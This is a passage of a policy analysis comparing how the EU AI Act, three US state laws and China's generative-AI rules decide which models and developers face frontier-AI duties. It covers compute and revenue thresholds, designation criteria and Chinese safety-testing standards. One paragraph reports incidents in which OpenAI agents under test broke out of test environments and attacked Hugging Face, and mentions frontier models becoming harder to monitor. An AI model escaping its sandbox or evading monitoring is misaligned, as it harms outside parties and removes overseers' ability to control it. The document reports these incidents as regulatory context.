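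The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Commission can act on its own initiative on any information the panel gives it. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate.

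The panel has 60 members and held its first meeting before enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is its chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission can also get information through a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, all of which it has opened. An engineer who knows that a model passed 10^25 without a notification could report it through the whistleblower tool.

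### The Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation under Article 52(4). Prighter, a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, reproduces the Annex on its website.

| Point | Criterion | What it could add for a model below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Little alone, since a model may use only a small part of its parameters for each token |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Good data can make a model stronger than its compute suggests |
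| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy of training | The Commission can work from indirect signs where it has no reliable compute figure |
| (d) | Input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image, with the state of the art for each, and special types of data such as biological sequences | The Commission can compare a model with the best of its own kind |
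| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | The most direct evidence of capability |
| (f) | High impact on the EU's internal market because of reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access | A widely used model could qualify even if it is not among the strongest |
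| (g) | Number of registered end-users | The same for users in general, with no figure attached |

The criteria in (a) to (c) overlap heavily with the presumption. Training compute grows with both active parameters and training tokens, so a model with low compute will usually have relatively few of one or the other. The Commission would have to base the designation of such a model mainly on the quality of its data or on the later criteria.

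Of these criteria, (e) is the closest to the legal test. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page also lists a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use as example criteria for designation, without ranking them above the others. A model that can operate a computer for hours without supervision may therefore be a stronger candidate than one with the same exam scores that only answers questions. The Commission judges this from the model's abilities, not from how much the developer spent on it.

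When a model reaches 10,000 business users, the Act presumes only that it has a high impact on the internal market. That is one of seven criteria, so the figure is not a second threshold like 10^25. Under Recital 111, the decision should rest on an overall assessment. The Annex does not weight the criteria, so no single one is strictly necessary or sufficient.

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users is low for a commercial provider. A company selling a cheap model through an online interface could reach it with a model that is far from the frontier. The word "registered" also makes the criterion hard to apply to open models. If anyone can download the weights without an account, thousands of firms may use the model while the provider has no registered users. The Commission could still rely on the other criteria, or try to show the model's reach without the presumption.

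Whether a model can qualify for the upper tier through reach alone is an open legal question. Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to the upper tier's, which suggests that a weaker model could qualify through its impact. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a provider would surely argue that a popular but mediocre model can't present such a risk. The Commission would presumably resist this argument, since its older answers include models with an equivalent impact among the sources of systemic risk.

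Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre brought together outside experts to develop ways of categorizing models (European Commission, 2025). The resulting collection of studies includes *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025). The studies informed the Commission's work but don't commit it to a position.

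### Getting out again

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account and "may decide to reassess", but Article 52(5) does not require it to do so. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

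Because the reasons must be "new", the provider can rely only on developments since the designation. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January because it matches the best models on several benchmarks. If three competitors have released much stronger models by August, the provider can cite those releases in its request. It could probably also cite a collapse in its number of users. It could not use the request to argue that the Commission misread the benchmarks in January, because that reason already existed at the time. It would have to take that argument to the EU's courts.

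Models that enter the tier through the compute presumption have no comparable procedure. Article 52(5) covers only models designated under paragraph 4, and a provider that relies on Article 52(2) has to present its arguments with the notification. A model that passed 10^25 FLOP and equalled the best models when its provider notified it may be far behind two years later, but the presumption still applies because its compute total hasn't fallen. The provider could argue that the model no longer "has" high-impact capabilities within the meaning of Article 51(1)(a), and the definition supports this argument because its standard rises as the best models improve. Articles 51 and 52 don't describe how to make that argument or when the Commission must answer.

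This looks more like a gap in the drafting than a deliberate choice. The extra work may be small for a large company that is also maintaining a newer model, and the company may withdraw the old one instead. The gap matters more to a small company with one ageing product.

### Practice so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a list as of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began to apply. It also doesn't seem to have published how many notifications it has received, or announced any rebuttal decision or designation.

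Some websites claim that the Commission has already designated particular models, but they cite no official decision. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which tracks enforcement of the Act, covers the Commission's questions to AI companies and mentions no designation. The websites may be confusing designation with classification. A model above 10^25 FLOP is in the upper tier without any decision by the Commission unless its provider rebuts the presumption, so a writer might loosely call it "designated".

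Without the list, a company that builds on someone else's model can't look up whether that model is in the upper tier, and outside researchers can't check whether a provider that should have notified has done so. A complete list may be hard to compile at the moment, partly because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Article 52(6) contains no exception for that, and a partial list would still be useful.

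The best public evidence of how the Commission sees the tier comes from its first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026 under Article 91. One of the two sets, according to Mondaq, concerned safety and security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other concerned copyright and summaries of training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, said that the safety set went to about ten firms with the most advanced models and the copyright set to about twenty (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). This fits the Commission's statement that it had written to more than thirty firms altogether (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026). Mondaq gives more than thirty for the copyright set alone,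 probably by misreading the total.

The sources also give different dates for the letters. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents AI providers before the regulator, so he was in a better position to know when the letters arrived. Virkkunen posted about the enforcement effort on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

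According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. So the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, must have a working view of which companies are in the upper tier, even without a published list. If the companies that received these questions are the ones Virkkunen described, that tier includes about ten companies. This is compatible with the CSIS count of about eighteen models above 10^25, since several companies have more than one. It is still only an inference, because a request for information isn't a designation and Virkkunen described the ten by how advanced their models are, not by their legal status.

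The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also names Google. The reports do not name the Chinese companies. Their inclusion shows that the Commission applies the rules to foreign providers in practice.

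Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", providers of general-purpose models can be fined for ignoring them or answering incorrectly. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies are free not to answer a simple request only for some AI systems that the Office supervises. If a general-purpose model provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model.

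ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen described using outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't expressly require outside experts to do it. The commitment to use them is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which allows exceptions. The Commission also sent the firms guidance on how to carry out external evaluations, so it may be trying to make them the normal way of meeting Article 55.

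On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of test environments. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and which models had caused them. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, it also asked about changes to the companies' safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

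Classification also depends on providers. The presumption works only if a company calculates its compute honestly and notifies the Commission, and a rebuttal starts from the company's own forecasts. An open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, which Uuk also summarizes, argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute use and evaluation results.

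It is uncertain how far the AI Office can do this already. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen, the office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds. They could presumably check a compute calculation without much trouble, but forecasting how an unfinished model will compare with the best models is much harder, even for the lab building it.

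## Company revenue: the second test in California, New York and Illinois

In California, New York and Illinois, most of a developer's duties depend on its revenue, which the EU does not consider when classifying a model. A company that trains, or begins to train, a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer, with much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

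A company can leave and re-enter the upper tier, but it probably can't leave the lower one. A frontier developer is anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that retires its only such model seems to remain one. The revenue test, however, applies anew each January. A company could have the heavier duties in 2027, lose them in 2028 after a year of low revenue and regain them in 2029, all with the same model. Even while it has those duties, its framework has to cover only its frontier models, so it could leave out a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations.

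### Which duties fall on which tier

| State | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| California | Transparency report with basic facts about each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; no retaliation against covered employees who report dangers | Published framework, reviewed yearly; risk assessments and results in the transparency report; summaries of internal-use assessments; anonymous reporting channel for staff; civil penalties |
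| New York | The same basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements | Framework, assessment results and internal-use summaries as in California; disclosure statement every two years; a share of the regulator's costs; civil penalties |
| Illinois | The same basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements | Framework and yearly outside audits from 2028; risk assessments in the transparency report; yearly disclosure statement; anonymous reporting channel for staff |

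All three states also give every frontier developer 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definitions of the two tiers match, but the duties differ in places. In California, a large developer may submit its summaries of internal-use risk on a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the developer needs the new state office's agreement to use another schedule. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

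New York's act has no whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California's law, the act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. A large private university in California can take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations for research, it would presumably be a large frontier developer under California's law.

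New York's disclosure statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of a privately held developer, and Morrison Foerster says that the office must publish a list of the companies that file. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies accept that they are in the upper tier. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but the act doesn't define that term. A court would probably read it as a frontier model from a large frontier developer.

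The start dates in Illinois are less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine dates the whistleblower duties to January 2027, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts them in January 2028, together with transparency and incident reports.

### From training cost to revenue

SB 1047, the earliest of these bills, combined the compute threshold with the model's training cost and had no test for company revenue. In his veto message, reproduced in a September 2025 California Legislature analysis, Newsom criticized the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. A year later he signed a law whose main duties depend on both compute and company revenue.

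SB 53 originally had no revenue test. In early July 2025, the bill covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, and the Attorney General could have changed that definition by regulation from 2027. At a committee hearing on 16 July, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a second condition of $100 million in annual gross revenue. According to the California Legislature analysis for that hearing, the condition was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the number came from a transparency framework that the AI developer Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

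The same analysis presents the revenue test as the committee's response to doubts about compute thresholds from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the experts whom Newsom convened after his veto. The group had concluded that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny. But it had also specifically advised against tests based on the developer, such as revenue. Its report called generic thresholds of this kind "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape" because small companies can build influential and risky models.

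Amendments of 5 September raised the threshold to $500 million and created the lower tier. The California Legislature lists the higher threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns and gives no separate reason for the figure. Under the version agreed at the July hearing, a company with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue would have had no duties, and one with $300 million would have had all of them. Under the final version, both have only the basic duties. The amendments relieved mid-sized companies of most of their work and restored some duties for the smallest ones, which the bill had covered in full until the July hearing.

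New York first based its company test on compute spending. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to a "large developer", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The spending condition added very little, because an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute by itself. The total mattered mainly for distilled models, which had a separate rule.

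The act still contained the cost thresholds when Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but legislators had promised to replace them with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. They did so in March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new thresholds are the same as California's. Hochul's stated aim of building on California's framework and giving the leading technology states a common standard explains why New York adopted a revenue test, but doesn't show that revenue is the right measure.

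The switch changed which companies have the full set of duties. Suppose a startup with no revenue spends $150 million on compute to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would have had every duty under the original New York act, but has only the basic ones under the amended act. Now suppose a retailer with $80 billion in revenue trains a model of the same size after chip rents have fallen to $1.60 an hour. Since 10^26 operations take 56 million hours of H100 time, the compute would cost about $90 million. The original act would not have covered the retailer, but the amended act puts it in the upper tier.

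Illinois legislators adopted California's two-tier definition. When Pritzker signed the act, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and pass the costs on to ordinary people, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That fits a law aimed at a few rich companies, but he didn't discuss revenue as a measure. The article wrongly describes the covered models as those that generate more than $500 million a year. The test counts all revenue of the developer and its affiliates, including from businesses unrelated to AI.

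### What the revenue test is for

SB 53's revenue test seems intended to pick out well-resourced companies. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", in the text that AGORA reproduces. The September analysis also describes the two tiers as a way to put stricter duties on better-resourced companies while keeping a minimum for everyone. On this view, the compute test identifies models that might be dangerous, and the revenue test identifies companies that can afford to meet the stricter duties.

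This answers part of the complaint that revenue doesn't indicate danger. It doesn't explain why a company that can pay for 10^26 operations would struggle to write a framework. At $2 an hour for an H100, the compute alone costs about $112 million. Staff, data and failed runs add to that, and the framework would be a small part of the budget. The test will make more sense if compute becomes much cheaper. At 50 cents an hour, the same run would cost $28 million, and some small companies might cross the compute threshold.

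Anthropic gave a different justification in a letter to the California Legislature supporting SB 53. The Legislature quotes Anthropic as approving of the exemption for smaller companies because they are "less likely to develop powerful models". That is probably true of small companies in general, but the argument is weakest for the ones the revenue test affects, which have already trained a model above 10^26 or started to.

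The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the revenue test in a joint letter, arguing that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build models as capable as those of large ones. The point is sound, but DeepSeek is a poor example. The pre-training run for DeepSeek-V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far below California's threshold of 10^26, so the model would fall outside the law whatever its developer's revenue. The three groups also had an interest in the outcome, since they represent large companies that would bear the heavier duties.

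### Hard cases

A lab that raises $3 billion from investors, earns $5 million from a pilot product and trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations would be in the lower tier, because money from selling shares isn't revenue in ordinary accounting. It would not have to write a framework and would not face civil penalties.

Interest on the money might change this. At 4%, the $3 billion would earn $120 million a year, well below the threshold, but a lab holding $15 billion would earn $600 million, which is above it. SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", and companies usually report interest separately from revenue, so the lab could argue that interest doesn't count. The state would have some ground to disagree because of the word "gross".

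In all three states, the revenue test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, whose rocket and satellite business earns billions of dollars a year, so xAI would pass the test even if Grok earned nothing. SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 probably didn't change this, because Elon Musk already controlled both companies.

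Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. If he controls both, the fund's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total, even though the fund earns it in China. A hedge fund's income depends on the markets, so an AI developer under common control with one could move between tiers because of share prices. For example, a hypothetical fund that manages $10 billion and charges 1% of assets plus 20% of gains would earn $200 million in a year when its investments rise 5%, and $700 million in a year when they rise 30%. For DeepSeek, this will matter in practice only once it starts training a model above 10^26 operations.

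Minority investors are harder to classify. California and New York don't define "control", so it is unclear whether a cloud company that owns 30% of a lab and supplies all its chips controls the lab. The lab would usually argue that the cloud company doesn't.

The definition also leaves unclear when a takeover makes a developer large. Suppose an unrelated company with $10 billion in revenue buys a small frontier developer in June 2027. If the test counts what the developer's current affiliates earned in 2026, the developer becomes large on the day of the sale. If it counts only the group as it existed in 2026, the developer doesn't become large until January 2028. The first reading seems to fit the definition's purpose better, because the developer can draw on its new owner's resources immediately.

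**A large retailer with one model.** A retailer with $80 billion in revenue that trains a single general-purpose assistant with 1.2 × 10^26 operations falls into the upper tier, even if it earns nothing from the model. It must publish a framework and send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state, much like a company whose only business is AI. The Working Group warned that developer-level thresholds could catch established companies that are merely exploring AI in this way. The compute test removes most such cases, because a retailer that is only experimenting is unlikely to spend $100 million on one training run. A retailer that did would have more in common with an AI company than the Working Group assumed.

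**Crossing the threshold mid-year.** Suppose a lab with a frontier model earns $10 million in January 2027 and adds $5 million each month, so that it earns $65 million in December. Newspapers would report annualized revenue of $780 million, but its revenue for the calendar year is only $450 million, so it stays in the lower tier throughout 2028. If it keeps growing at the same pace, it passes $500 million for the year in July 2028 and ends the year with $1.17 billion, but the heavier duties don't begin until 1 January 2029.

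A one-year delay is long for a business growing this fast. The lab could release several new models in 2028 without publishing any risk assessments, while a competitor in the upper tier would have to publish one for each new model. SB 53 has no grace period, so the lab would need a complete framework on the first day of 2029, possibly before it had closed its 2028 accounts, and it would be sensible to prepare in the autumn.

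A company close to the threshold could also stay below it on purpose. One with $495 million in revenue by mid-December might delay a $10 million contract until January and stay in the lower tier for another year. Fixed thresholds usually have this weakness, though few fast-growing companies would want to show investors lower sales to avoid writing a framework.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

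In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. They suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. They argue that compute thresholds for single models are becoming less reliable as developers improve models through reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use.

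They also argue that much of the risk comes from a company's activities as a whole. Thieves can steal a developer's model weights, or the developer can give an unreleased model too much access to the company's systems. A developer's security and internal controls affect every model it has. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, without waiting for a particular product to pass a threshold.

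The three state laws are partly entity-based. Their heavier duties concern the company's governance, security and internal use of models, but apply only once the company has a model above 10^26 operations or has begun training one. A developer that trained ten different models with 9 × 10^25 operations each would have no duties under any of the three laws, even though it had used 9 × 10^26 operations in total and might have as much expertise as any competitor. A trigger based on the company's research spending would cover it.

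The main weakness of an entity trigger is that it misses a dangerous model from a small company. It is plausible that abilities that depend on scale usually appear first at the biggest spenders, so a rule for those companies would cover a dangerous ability of this kind when it is new and poorly understood. But a small company may reproduce the ability a year later with a fraction of the money and fewer precautions, and would then have no duty to assess the risk.

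Revenue is also a weak version of the entity approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested trigger measures how much effort a company puts into AI, whereas group revenue mostly measures sales of all its products. Anthropic's 2026 proposal, which would cover companies with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, is closer to their idea. The table applies both size tests to four invented companies, assuming that each has a model above 10^26 and that only AI research counts.

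| Company | Yearly figures | State laws | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily funded lab | $5 million revenue; $1.2 billion research | Below | Above |
| Lab with a hedge-fund affiliate | $100 million AI revenue; $700 million fund revenue; $300 million research | Above | Below |
| Retailer with one model | $80 billion revenue, none from AI; $200 million research | Above | Below |
| Growing lab | $450 million AI revenue; $900 million research | Below | Below |

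Anthropic's test gives more sensible results for the first three. It covers the lab that spends over a billion dollars a year on AI and excludes the retailer. It would also usually cover a new developer earlier, because spending comes before sales. But it still has an abrupt cutoff, as the growing lab shows, and a company that trained a dangerous model for $150 million would be below both thresholds.

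A test based on AI revenue would also be harder to apply. Group revenue appears in a company's accounts, but someone has to decide which sales count as AI revenue. If a search engine puts AI-written answers above its advertisements, nobody can say exactly how much of the advertising income the model earned. This would matter for a mid-sized software company that adds an assistant to a product it already sells, because it would have a strong incentive to credit the sales to the old product. The biggest technology companies would meet the research condition anyway.

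## Services offered to the public: the Chinese trigger

Under China's 2023 Interim Measures, a company's duties depend on the services it offers to the public, not on its revenue or the size of its models. A lab could train the largest model in the world, use it only in its own offices and have no duties under the Measures.

The Chinese trigger follows from the regulator's main concern. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an analysis of the 2023 draft, describe that concern as people using generative AI to manipulate public opinion or mobilize crowds with sensitive or false information. Such information has to reach an audience to have that effect, so it makes sense to regulate services offered to the public.

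### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation AGORA reproduces, covers services offered to the public that generate text, images, audio, video or other content, wherever the provider is located. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration is to ask other agencies to take "technical measures" under Article 20, which in practice would mean blocking the service.

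Article 2 excludes organizations that don't serve the mainland public, so a bank that gives 50,000 employees an internal assistant is outside the Measures. The Measures apply if the bank adds the same assistant to its customers' app. The exclusion applies regardless of the model's size or the purpose of the research.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that uses generative AI to provide such services, including "through programmable interfaces and other means". A programmable interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. A model company can therefore be a provider even if consumers never see its name. But the definition refers back to the services in Article 2, so an API supplier still seems to need some connection to the public.

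Every provider must use lawfully obtained training data, label generated images and video, handle complaints and stop illegal output. During an inspection it must also explain the source, scale and type of its training data, according to another translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023). Article 17 adds the security assessment and the algorithm filing only for services that can sway public opinion.

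Article 6 of the draft that the Cyberspace Administration released on 11 April 2023 required every provider to submit a security assessment and register its algorithms. The draft's definition of a provider already included companies that offered only an API. As Sun and Zeng explain, the draft treated all generative AI services as able to influence public opinion. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the assessment to services that have this ability, and the final Article 17 does so on paper.

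The draft also caused confusion because a widely circulated English translation of Article 2 suggested that the draft covered research and development of generative AI products as well as public services. Sun and Zeng thought this was a misreading and that the rules applied only where a company served the public. The express exclusion in the final text settled the question in favour of the narrower scope.

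Neither version of the Measures defines "the public". Sun and Zeng asked whether the term would cover a service open only to certain institutions, or customized products that a company builds from one model for individual clients. The final Measures clearly exclude a company's internal use, but they don't specify whether either of these cases is covered.

### The public-opinion category

The phrase "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" is older than generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security defined it in November 2018, in provisions on security assessments for internet services. The definition lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It also covers any other service that gives the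 public a channel to express opinions or can mobilize people to do specific things.

Regulators then reused the category for AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes it as a trigger in the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. It is also a trigger in the rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, in force since January 2023.

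A chatbot doesn't fit the 2018 definition very well. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so a provider could argue that its service gives the public no channel for opinions. The authorities could answer that the general clause requires only the ability to mobilize people, and that a service answering political questions for a million users has it. This argument is weak for a chatbot that only helps with cooking, though most chatbots will discuss other subjects if the user insists.

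In practice the category seems to be very broad, reaching well beyond the forums and chat rooms of the 2018 list. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangzhou newspaper, reported in July that seven models that run on the user's phone had completed filing, including Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which can rewrite a text message.

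The total doesn't prove that the authorities treat every public chatbot as a public-opinion service. The notice doesn't explain why any particular service belongs in the category, and nobody has published a count of the public services that never filed. Some providers may have filed out of caution, and they had good reason to, because the Measures contain no procedure like the EU's rebuttal for showing that a service lacks the relevant ability.

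### Filing and registration

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, a procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The authorities have since created a separate procedure for generative services, and Chinese lawyers often call it "large model filing". A company may need both filings, and Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a guide to rules for companion apps, lists them as separate steps.

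The November notice describes two routes for a service, full filing and registration. The last step of full filing is with the national Cyberspace Administration. The local cyberspace office registers applications that directly use a model someone else has already filed, through an API or otherwise. For example, a travel company that builds a trip planner on another firm's filed model can register it locally. If the company used its own model, or one that nobody had filed, it would presumably need full filing. Registration should be easier because the underlying model has already been assessed.

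The Cyberspace Administration published figures every two months in the second half of 2026. The table combines the November notice with two earlier ones, which the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) summarized in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Total filed at end of period | Total registered at end of period |
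|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings barely changed over the six months, while new registrations more than tripled. Most of the recent growth therefore came from companies that built on other companies' models.

These are counts of services, and many services can use the same model, so the counts can't be compared directly with outside estimates of how many models exceed the EU's compute threshold.

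Outsiders can also check compliance more easily than in the EU or the US states. Once an application is online, its provider must show users which filed or registered service it relies on, including the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### What the assessment tests

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published a translation (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard is mainly for public-opinion services and supports their filing and registration. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but a provider that ignored it would have to convince the authorities in some other way that its service is safe. Several companies that have to pass the tests, including Baidu,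 Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft them.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography
- nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven concern other people's rights, such as their health, reputation or privacy
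- two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

The provider writes its own question banks, which must cover every language and type of content that the service supports. The main bank contains questions that might lead the model to produce content in one of the 31 risk categories. It needs at least 50 questions for each category in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. The bank must have 2,000 questions and these minimums account for 1,130, so the provider decides how to spread the other 870.

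Two smaller question banks test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The second covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so that a model can't pass by declining to discuss anything sensitive.

| What the provider tests | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
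| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider must update the question banks at least monthly, keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords that it updates weekly, and organize a new assessment after an important change to the model. The 90% mark applies to the model's original output before filtering, so a provider can't pass by adding a strict filter.

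The pass marks are averages, so a model can fail one category completely and still pass. Suppose the main bank has 2,000 questions, 20 of them about trade secrets. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these. If the model disclosed a secret in response to each of them but answered everything else acceptably, it would score about 99%.

An average pass rate of 90% may be tolerable for insults or inaccurate answers. It would make little sense for instructions on making a pathogen, since a model that gave good instructions one time in ten would be very dangerous.

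The 31 types don't explicitly include biological weapons, help with cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A tester could test some of these subjects under broader categories. Questions about making a nerve agent could come under terrorism, national security or danger to people's health. But the standard doesn't require such questions, and a provider could meet all the minimums without writing one.

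The standard's security rules require providers to check their models for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and monitor for attacks such as malicious instructions in a user's input. These rules protect the model and its users from attackers, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone attack others.

The tests also differ from capability evaluations in that they check how a model behaves when someone asks it an inappropriate question, so even a weak model could fail if it swears at users. Capability evaluations aim to measure what a model can do, often after evaluators remove its tendency to refuse.

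The Chinese committee responsible for the standard published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 that discusses misuse for weapons and future loss of control. The framework is guidance and sets no trigger for testing.

It is less clear how strictly the authorities apply the tests. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that they can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

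### Human-like services

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules for services that imitate people (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). The rules have been in force since 15 July and cover AI that simulates a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship or support. They don't cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research tools if these don't involve such interaction, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

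A provider must carry out a security assessment when it:

- launches a human-like service or adds a human-like function to an existing one
- uses new technology that changes the service substantially
- reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- finds security risks that could affect national security or the public interest.

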